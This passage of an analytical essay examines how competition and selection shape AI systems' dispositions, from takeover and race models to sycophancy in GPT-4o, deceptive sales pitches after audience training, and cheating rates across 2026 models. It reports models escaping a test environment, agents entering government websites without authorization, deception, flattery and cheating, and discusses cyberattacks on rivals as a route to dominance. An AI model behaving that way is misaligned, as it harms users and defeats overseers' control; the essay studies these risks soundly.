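| 40% | 22% | 0.6% | about 1 in 7.5 million |

For an even chance of a complete takeover, s has to be about 13 times the chance that the competition ends in any given generation. In the middle row that chance is about 7 per cent, so s has to be close to 1.

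Nobody has measured the yearly chance that the competition ends, and uncertainty about it makes a long competition more likely than the average alone would suggest. If the true figure is equally likely to be 5 or 35 per cent, the average is still 20, but the chance that competition lasts ten years rises from 11 to 31 per cent. Nearly all of that 31 per cent comes from the case where the figure is 5.

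If the competition ends early, a disposition that was spreading can disappear. Suppose one starts in 10 per cent of systems with s at 0.3, so that it reaches 21 per cent after a year and 62 per cent after three. If a single system takes over after one year, and every system is equally likely to be the one that does, the disposition has a 79 per cent chance of disappearing. The values that last are the winner's, and it may have won only because it was more capable.

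### Being stronger than anyone and stronger than everyone

The usual story about dominance involves growth that feeds on itself, in which better AI systems speed up the research that produces still better ones. Write A for a developer's capability and suppose

dA/dt = kA^φ

where k is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. Now put two developers on this curve, one with a head start. If φ is 1, both grow exponentially and the leader stays ahead by the same factor. If φ is below 1, the rival closes the gap in relative terms. If φ is above 1, the leader's relative lead keeps widening.

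When φ is 1 and capability doubles every d months, a leader with a head start of h months is 2^(h/d) times as capable as its rival. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A three-month head start makes the leader 1.7 times as capable if capability doubles every four months, 2.8 times if it doubles every two months, and about 90 times if it doubles every two weeks.

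In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Millidge reaches the same condition, that the doubling time must be much shorter than the gap to the nearest rival. He leans weakly toward thinking it won't be met, because training a successor takes three to six months, the returns to AI research seem less than proportional, and developers need months or years to expand their supply of chips and electricity. But he adds that agent software could improve much faster than the models inside it.

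The leader would still have to turn a large lead into power over its rivals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead big enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Millidge thinks a cyberattack on rival developers is the fastest way to turn superior intelligence into such an advantage, because an intruder could delete a competitor's models or quietly corrupt its code. Winning elections or cornering the chip market would probably take too long for a developer with a lead of only a few months.

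Millidge mainly argues that a system can be stronger than any one rival without being stronger than all of them together. Suppose five developers hold 28, 20, 18, 17 and 17 per cent of the total strength. The leader can beat any one of the others but loses to any two together. To be safe against all four, it needs more than half of the total. If its growth rate exceeds theirs by 0.1 per generation, it needs about nine generations, or three years if a generation takes four months. If its strength relative to theirs doubles each generation, it needs less than six months.

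Rivals therefore have time to combine against a leader that grows slowly, but very little time if it grows fast. Millidge expects a fairly stable oligopoly of AI systems, by analogy with multiplayer strategy games, where players see that a strong opponent will snowball and join forces early. The analogy somewhat overstates a coalition's prospects, as he partly concedes, because players in a game communicate instantly and care only about winning. A weak developer might prefer to join the leader on good terms. And if a coalition defeats the leader and then stays together, competition still ends, with the coalition as the winner.

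### What a race does to the winner

The contest for dominance could also affect how carefully the winner built its system. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level q between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus q, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Each team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

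Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all choose the same q. A team that lowers q by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth qe to it. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when qe/μ = 1/n, so teams choose q = μ/(en), or full safety (q = 1) if that exceeds 1.

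The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2. An e of 1 means that a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster, and a μ of 2 means that the spread in capability matters twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

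Knowledge increases the risk of disaster here because a team that sees a close rival has a reason to cut corners. Lower enmity reduces the risk. With five teams that know everything, halving the enmity e lowers it from 67 to 45 per cent.

The most capable team wins in every column, since all the teams cut their precautions and the weaker ones never overtake it. The race makes that team more careless, but it doesn't select for carelessness, because the same team would have won anyway.

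The computer scientist The Anh Han and his colleagues Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts found in 2020 that carelessness can spread. In their model, developers race in pairs for a large prize and copy the strategies of those who do well. A developer that skips safety work moves v times as fast but runs a risk r of losing everything in a setback. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) restates their result that, in short races, selection favours carelessness when r lies between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), even though the developers would do better if all were careful.

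Suppose careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, the prize is worth 100 per unit of time and the risk of a setback is 50 per cent. Two careful developers expect 50 each. Two careless ones expect 37.5 each (0.5 × 1.5 × 50). A careless developer facing a careful one expects 75, and the careful one gets nothing. Carelessness is the better choice against either opponent, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

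When v is 1.5, the troublesome range is a risk of 33 to 78 per cent. Near the top of this range, carefulness and carelessness are both stable. At a risk of 70 per cent, for example, a population stays careful if more than 82 per cent of its developers start out careful, and otherwise becomes careless.

The two models predict different winners because they treat accidents differently. A disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model hurts every team, whereas a setback in Han and colleagues' model hurts only the developer that took the risk. Han and colleagues also count only developers' payoffs when they judge what is best collectively. They find that when the risk of a setback is below 33 per cent, everyone should be careless and no regulation is necessary, which would not follow if setbacks harmed the public.

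In all of the models, a race that ends early tends to end with a system that its developer built in a hurry. Its values are less likely to be the ones the developer intended, and they have had little testing in a market.

### Mergers of companies and of AI systems

A merger ends the competition between two companies, but it ends selection between their systems only if one system replaces the other. In 2023 Google combined its research groups Google Brain and DeepMind, which had trained separate language models, and the combined group built Gemini, so two lineages became one. When SpaceX bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, the number of leading lineages stayed the same because SpaceX had no comparable model of its own.

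Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, since races with fewer teams are usually safer in their model. In the table above, going from five teams to three lowers the chance of disaster from 60 to 33 per cent if nobody knows any team's capability, and from 67 to 53 per cent if everybody knows every team's capability. But merging also leaves fewer lineages, which gives chance more influence over which values survive.

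OpenAI's 2018 charter pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building human-level general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) describes its work as guided by five core principles, beginning with "democratization", and does not repeat the pledge. Even if the pledge still holds, OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, so the pledge hardly changes the odds that competition ends.

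AI systems might also end the competition by merging or by dividing the world by treaty. Millidge suggests that powerful systems stuck in a stalemate could share resources in proportion to their strength. This would preserve values that selection would have removed. Suppose two systems with different goals control 70 and 30 per cent of resources, and the stronger's growth rate is higher by 0.3 per generation. After nine generations of competition, the weaker would have about 3 per cent. If they made a deal at the start, the weaker could keep 30 per cent permanently.

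A stronger system that foresaw its own growth would reject those terms and ask for more than 70 per cent. The weaker one would have reason to agree, since its position gets worse with every generation it waits. Stability analysis would then help to predict the terms of the deal, even though selection never finished. The competition would continue, however, unless each side could verify that the other was keeping to the deal.

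### The pauses of 2026

Developers stopped or delayed some of their own work several times in 2026. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.) Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close.

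Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much smaller figure on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. The project's model puts the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The figure is smaller because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits. Even the full six weeks is only about a third of a four-month generation, so the delay slows one competitor briefly and doesn't stop any of them.

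Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this to matter more. If the wait stayed in place while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei would like a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. By Lifland's estimates, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Such a wait slows self-reinforcing growth, so it lengthens the doubling time d in the formula above and makes dominance less likely.

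OpenAI stopped more of its work for a shorter time. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company first paused frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. In September it paused training of its most advanced models again, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates that pause from 20 September to 1 October, about a tenth of a generation. Its existing models stayed on sale throughout, so customers kept choosing between them and rival models.

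A pause by all the leading developers at once would be different. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of coordinating one with rival companies at a staff meeting in September. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) says agreement may be hard to reach. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backed collective action by developers and government measures to set the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also wants to slow down, but considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

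In November, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact would leave developers competing under stricter rules, which might change what selection favours. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Their lawsuit is the only one of these measures that would stop competition at the frontier, and even a complete victory would not bind developers in China or people who adapt published weights.

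The AI Futures Project wants to go much further than any of the companies. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it proposed in July that the world delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Short pauses take time away from selection, but a long, partial slowdown like this one could make stability analysis more useful, because developers would redesign their systems less drastically while customers went on choosing among them for another 13 years. If products still turned over every four months, that would be 39 generations, enough for a disposition with an s of 0.24 to go from 1 to 99 per cent.

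### If competition never ends

Competition might never end in any of these ways. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it goes on indefinitely, and otherwise the 20 per cent chance of ending each year, the probability that it lasts 31 years rises from 0.1 per cent to 30 per cent. Forecasts that need decades of selection would then deserve far more weight.

Competition might not end completely even if one system became dominant. Parts of that system could still compete for its resources, and the parts that got more would gradually change it. If AI systems spread beyond the solar system, a central authority would have trouble controlling its distant descendants because messages would take years to travel between them.

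Even if competition lasts, it may not keep selecting among values. Suppose one AI system wants to help people and another wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Both need resources first. The helpful system can copy whatever its rival does to get them, and behave differently only when it uses them. The two then grow equally fast, so s is zero and their starting shares persist however long the competition lasts. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. If it is true, neither hopeful nor pessimistic forecasters can predict an AI system's ultimate goals from competition, and the values developers give the first systems matter a great deal.

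The assumption is weak partly because it requires a system to keep its values while it redesigns itself. A lineage that wants its successors to share its goals must use resources to check them, while a lineage that accepts any successors does not. If checking reduces growth by 5 per cent per generation, the lineage that doesn't check goes from 1 to 99 per cent of the population in about 180 generations. That is 60 years at four months per generation, or half a year if AI systems replace themselves daily.

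A lineage that checks its successors perfectly also spreads its values poorly. Suppose that spending a share c of resources on checking leaves a fraction 0.0025/c of successors with altered values. The original values then spread in proportion to (1 − c)(1 − 0.0025/c). This peaks at 0.90 when c is 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent of successors with altered values. Raising c to 20 per cent cuts that fraction to about 1 per cent but lowers the result to 0.79. Competition therefore favours somewhat unreliable copying, which gives selection new values to act on.

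A defender of strategy copying can answer that better tools will make checking easy. AI systems can copy themselves exactly and may be able to inspect one another's goals, which no human parent or ruler could do. The effort would still be hard to eliminate when a system changes its whole design, because it would have to establish that a new kind of mind had the old goals. Much of the disagreement about whether competition will keep shaping values is about how much effort checking will take.

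Copying also fails when the winning strategy conflicts with a system's values. A system that refuses to lie cannot copy a rival's lies, and one that protects people must provide them with food and clean air while its rival puts all its resources into growth. If this makes the system 1 per cent smaller relative to its rival each generation, it falls behind by a factor of about 20 over 300 generations.

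Agreements can prevent some of this. Two systems that want resources for some later purpose would both prefer to avoid an arms race that uses those resources up, so they have a reason to bargain. A system that values only growth, for its own sake, would have to give up the only thing it wants if it promised to stop growing. Others would have to prevent anyone from building such a system or keep it small by force, and an authority able to do that reliably could itself become the dominant power that ends the competition.

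## Look at what selection has done to deployed language models

If competition shapes the dispositions of AI systems, the chatbots people already use should show some effect of it. But the average chatbot in use can become more flattering for at least four reasons. A developer may train its chatbot on users' ratings, build several versions and release the most flattering one, or copy a competitor. Customers may also switch from a franker chatbot to a more flattering one, which shifts the average even if no chatbot changes.

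Suppose two developers each have half the market. The first has a chatbot that flatters users in 20 per cent of its answers and the second has one that does so in 10 per cent, so the average user is flattered in 15 per cent of answers. The first developer adds users' ratings to its training, and the candidate updates this produces flatter users in 26 per cent of answers on average. It releases the one users like best, which flatters them in 32 per cent, and its market share rises to 60 per cent. The second developer then copies that chatbot's style, and its own chatbot's rate of flattery rises from 10 to 20 per cent. The average user is now flattered in 27.2 per cent of answers.

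| Cause | Points added | Data that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ratings | 3 | The same model trained with and without the ratings |
| Choice of what to release | 3 | Flattery scores for every candidate, including the discarded ones |
| Customers' choice | 2.2 | Each user's choices over time, while the models stay the same |
| Imitation | 4 | Dated measurements of all developers' models, and records of whose outputs they trained on |

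Customers' switching added 2.2 points of the 12.2-point rise, but someone who measured only the average might attribute the whole rise to it. If the rival's chatbot picks up the leader's odd turns of phrase along with its flattery, imitation is a likelier explanation than two developers responding to the same customers, because customers don't pay for those phrases.

Developers keep most of this data to themselves. GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, is an exception, because the company published an account of how it produced one update that made the model flatter users, and reporters later interviewed OpenAI staff.

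### The GPT-4o case

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of the April 2025 update and used intelligence and safety scores to narrow them to a handful. They then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

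OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update despite objections from some testers that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard evaluations and A/B tests looked good, and that no test before release measured sycophancy. The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

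Both training and the release decision contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, it believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the ratings may not be the only cause. OpenAI then released the candidate that users liked best, against the judgement of staff who had talked to it. Customers switching between rival chatbots can have contributed little, because the update lasted only four days.

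Withdrawing HH did not remove the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said had been too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Some of the flattery therefore survived because it came with better capabilities. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

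In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that paying customers objected and the company brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, found that some users had built their work around the model's quirks and some paying customers thought they had the right to choose their tool. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

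On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated this at about 100,000 people, but ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February, so the number could be several times larger. Users protested again under the hashtag #Keep4o, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 #Keep4o posts by theme. The largest group, 30 per cent, concerned people's experiences with the model and their trust in OpenAI.

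GPT-4o went from being ChatGPT's default to 0.1 per cent of users in less than six months. This is very weak evidence of what customers prefer, because OpenAI had changed the default and anyone who wanted the old model had to select it. If customers had chosen freely, the fall would imply a selection strength of nearly 5 per four-month generation. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o's admirers directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down.

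Until the withdrawal, the case fits Heylighen's expectation that human ratings select for sycophancy. The company then pushed against flattery, lost some goodwill, and partly reversed course. A forecast based only on what users reward would have missed the push against flattery, and one based only on the company's stated intentions would have missed the partial reversal.

### How much flattery customers want

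Experiments in 2025 and 2026 tried to measure customers' preferences directly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated a sycophantic model's responses 9 per cent higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people discuss personal matters with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. Given the choice, 54.6 per cent chose to keep talking to the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to praise its objective advice.

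The sycophantic chatbot won 2.4 times as many choices as the average of the other two. If it had that advantage at every release, s would be about 0.9, and sycophantic chatbots would go from 1 to 99 per cent of all chatbots in about ten generations, or a little over three years.

Another experiment points the other way. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,510 people made economic and moral decisions, some of them after talking with a chatbot. The baseline chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported whatever the person was leaning towards. A second version, instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning, was roughly twice as biased. People found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again.

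The experiments are compatible if people like some flattery but dislike a lot of it. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot never took the user's side, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline did so gently. Other studies suggest the same. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated their satisfaction with an objective chatbot 3.76 and with an ordinary one 4.41. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared five degrees of flattery. Responses generally seemed warmest at the middle level, which validated the user but kept some balance, though in conflicts over personal relationships warmth rose again at the most extreme level.

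A preference of this kind would pull chatbots towards a moderate level of flattery and keep them there. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages of their conversations to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time. They think models may already be close to what users want. Developers could also be holding flattery down after the GPT-4o affair. Comparing developers that test for sycophancy with those that don't would help to distinguish these explanations.

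People who like a chatbot in an experiment won't necessarily pay for it, but market data show that customers can switch models very quickly. *The ATOM Report (2026)*, which tracks models with published weights, finds that Meta's share of the text these models processed peaked at 37.4 per cent in January 2025 and fell to zero by August. DeepSeek's two main models held up to 75.6 per cent on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in June 2025 and 31.1 per cent the following January. By the log-odds rule, that decline is a selection strength of about 1.1 per four-month generation, enough for a complete takeover in three years. But rivals' prices and abilities also changed over those months, so we can't tell how much of the decline was due to how DeepSeek's models behave.

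OpenRouter's records for individual accounts could provide better evidence. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure (2026)* uses a licensed dataset that shows which models each user used each day and whether they returned in later weeks. A researcher could find cases where a developer changed a model's manner but kept its price and abilities about the same, then check which users left. The records also suggest that customers compare models less than the large swings imply. Only 35.8 per cent of applications used two or more models in the latest month, and at least half sent all their text to a single one. Developers of these applications may choose mainly on price and ability, and never see how other models would have treated their users.

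### Training models to win an audience

The cleanest evidence on training comes from an experiment that changed only the training. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each message.

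The table shows results for the second method. The winning rate is from contests against the same model before training, so 50 per cent means no improvement. GPT-4o judged deception, which means misrepresenting a product in the sales task and spreading disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Winning rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
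| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six rows. One sales pitch claimed that a watch case was silicone, which the product description did not mention, and a post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased in both models. El and Zou report that these problems appeared even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

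The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent rise in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3-point gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. The increases in misrepresentation are also relative. Llama's 14 per cent rise in the sales task amounts to about one extra misleading pitch in 300.

In two rows, changes in deception also did not match changes in win rate. Qwen's sales pitches hardly improved, yet misrepresentation rose by 40 per cent, so customers' preference for misleading pitches can't be the whole explanation. Training may have made the model write more vivid copy and, as a by-product, invent claims. Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation. An experimenter could test whether the audience rewarded deception itself by holding a message's style fixed and adding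 or removing a false claim.

In the one task El and Zou checked with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost the same rate as the simulated audience. But neither audience ever received the product. A customer who found that it contained no silicone could return it, leave a bad review or buy elsewhere next time, and the experiment leaves all of this out. It therefore shows what happens when a developer trains on first impressions, which is close to the mistake OpenAI described when it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

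### The best of 27 versions

Developers can also select among finished versions of a model by their scores on a public ranking. On Chatbot Arena, people enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

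Choosing the version with the highest score favors luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points in either direction, so chance alone would lift the best of 27 identical copies about 20 points above its true score on average. When the versions differ, the winner is also more likely to be one that suits the site's voters. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

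Training on the site's data has a stronger effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits elsewhere. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. Several of the researchers disclose a stake in the ranking, because they had entered their own models.

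Neither practice requires anyone to switch products, so market shares would not reflect them. Both can also make rival developers' models more alike without imitation, because the developers are all aiming at the same voters. If all the leading chatbots adopted a similar manner, a forecaster could easily mistake the effect of a shared test for a stable market outcome.

*A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that such choices have had little effect on models' behaviour so far, because each A/B test of a proposed update yields a single bit of information. Choosing the best of 27 versions yields up to log₂ 27 bits, or nearly five. A company that ran one A/B test every day could collect up to 365 bits a year. Noise reduces all of these figures, but the comparison suggests that testing frequently matters more than occasionally comparing many versions.

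### Selection for restraint

Release decisions can also remove a disposition that would have helped a model compete. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

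In April 2025 OpenAI gave good user tests more weight than its staff's unease about GPT-4o's behaviour. It later promised to treat deception and similar problems as reasons to block a launch, and in September 2026 it kept that promise by stopping a release because of results about behaviour.

A filter of this kind can be much stronger than customers' choice. Suppose one candidate model in five deceives people, and tests catch nine in ten of the deceptive ones. Only 2.4 per cent of the released models would then deceive, which corresponds to a selection strength of 2.3 in a single release, about twice that of DeepSeek's decline on OpenRouter. But if a developer keeps retraining until a model passes, the filter increasingly selects for deception that the tests can't detect.

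The decision could also have been good business. Companies that let an agent act on their behalf don't want it to exceed its instructions, and OpenAI already faced lawsuits over harm to users. So the decision is evidence of selection for restraint, but not evidence that restraint would survive if it lost the company money.

### Rival models have not converged

If competition had already pushed developers towards one stable set of dispositions, their current models should behave alike. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. In October and November, Artificial Analysis measured how often models guess when they can't answer a question correctly. Models differ enormously on both tests.

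| Developer | Cheating rate | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8% | GPT-6.2 Astra 59% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1% | Claude Opus 5.5 50% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% | Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, Gemini 4 Argon 4% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok 4.7 50.9% | – |

The rates are an imperfect comparison. Artificial Analysis ran some models at a higher effort setting than others, and models that know more are left with harder questions to guess at. Measures of cheating also depend on who is looking for it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's cheating figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. Still, these problems are unlikely to turn a true difference of a few points into one of more than fifty.

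Selection may have had too little time to work. That is plausible for customers, who could hardly have chosen models using a cheating tracker that had only just appeared. It is less plausible for developers, since OpenAI soon followed GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exceeded its permissions in tests, with GPT-6 Astra, which never did. The high rates among other developers' models then suggest that those developers cared less about the problem, had more trouble fixing it, or were aiming at a different test.

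Another possibility is that selection against guessing is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI led Artificial Analysis's overall ranking in the autumn even though their models guessed on half or more of the questions they couldn't answer. If guessing reduced their sales, it didn't reduce them enough to end their lead in capability. Some of the pressure may even favour guessing, since a test that counts only right answers gives no credit for saying "I don't know".

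Markets with different needs could also keep the rates apart permanently. Suppose a customer gains 1 point from a right answer, loses c points from a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses if the model doesn't answer. Guessing is worthwhile if the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). Someone collecting ideas for a quiz may lose nothing from a wrong answer, so c is 0 and any guess is worthwhile. A lawyer who loses nine times as much from a wrong citation as they gain from a right one wants an answer only when the model is at least 90 per cent likely to be right. Models could specialise in one kind of customer or the other, like Millidge's plankton.

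This explanation fits guessing better than cheating. Few customers would pay for an agent that cheats on their tasks, although some might accept one that cheats more often if it is cheaper. Testing the explanation would require usage data by type of customer. Niches are likely if cautious models dominate legal work and confident ones dominate brainstorming, whereas weak selection is more likely if each kind of customer uses all the models about equally.

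The two tests also rank OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in opposite orders. OpenAI's model cheats least and guesses most, while Google's leading models guess least and cheat most of the three. With three developers, exactly opposite orders would arise by chance one time in six, so this proves little by itself. But it is a reason to doubt that competition is selecting for or against honesty as a single trait. A forecast about "honest AI" should specify whether honesty means admitting ignorance, following the rules of a task or something else.

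### Tournaments among language models

In "Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents" (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes simulated selection among language model agents. Groups of twelve agents, all running on the same model, could give resources to one another, and the receiver got twice what the giver gave up. Agents could see how others had recently behaved. After each generation the more successful half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'.

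Over ten generations, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the most cooperative and earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs of the same model, so the outcome depended on both the starting model and chance events early in the run.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) put language models into competition with older computer strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 3 points per round for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When one defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. A typical tournament started with 24 agents, two of each of twelve types, including tit-for-tat and one model each from OpenAI and Google. Every agent played every other. Each type's numbers then changed in proportion to the square of its score relative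 to the average, rounded to whole agents. A tournament lasted five phases, so the population reproduced only four times. The prompts included an instruction to maximise total score and stated the probability that the match would end after each round.

| Models and chance of ending after each round | Largest groups at the end | Changed in the last step? |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | Win-stay-lose-shift 6, grim trigger 5 | Yes |
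| Older models, 25% | Tit-for-tat 3 | No |
| Newer models, 10% | Bayesian 7 | Yes |
| Newer models, 25% | All twelve types 2 | No |
| Newer models, 75% | Gemini 16, suspicious tit-for-tat 8 | Yes |
| Newer models, 10%, with a random player added each phase | Bayesian 4, generous tit-for-tat 4 | No |
| Models from three companies, 10% | Bayesian 6, Gemini 6, Claude 5 | No |

Win-stay-lose-shift repeats a move that scored well and changes one that scored badly. Grim trigger defects for the rest of the match once its opponent defects. The Bayesian program works out which simple strategy its opponent is probably using and plays the best reply. Suspicious tit-for-tat opens with a defection, and generous tit-for-tat sometimes cooperates after its opponent defects.

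When matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, the tournament went as the theory predicts. Such matches last 1.3 rounds on average. A tit-for-tat player scores 4 against its own kind, but a constant defector scores 5.3 against tit-for-tat, so cooperation isn't stable. Gemini cooperated in 2 per cent of its moves and grew from 2 agents to 16. OpenAI's model cooperated in 96 per cent of its moves and disappeared by the third phase. With a 25 per cent chance of ending, tit-for-tat scores 12 and a defector scores 8, and in that tournament both models survived.

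Payne and Alloui-Cros call the newer models' 25 per cent tournament remarkably stable, because no type gained or lost a single agent. Their rounding rule explains at least part of this. A type with two agents gains a third only if it scores at least 12 per cent above average, and loses one only if it scores at least 13 per cent below. Smaller differences have no effect, however long they last. Without rounding, a type that scored 10 per cent above average would grow by about a fifth at each of the four steps, roughly doubling its numbers. Rounding could also have frozen the other three populations that stopped changing. The remaining three of the seven tournaments were still changing at the end.

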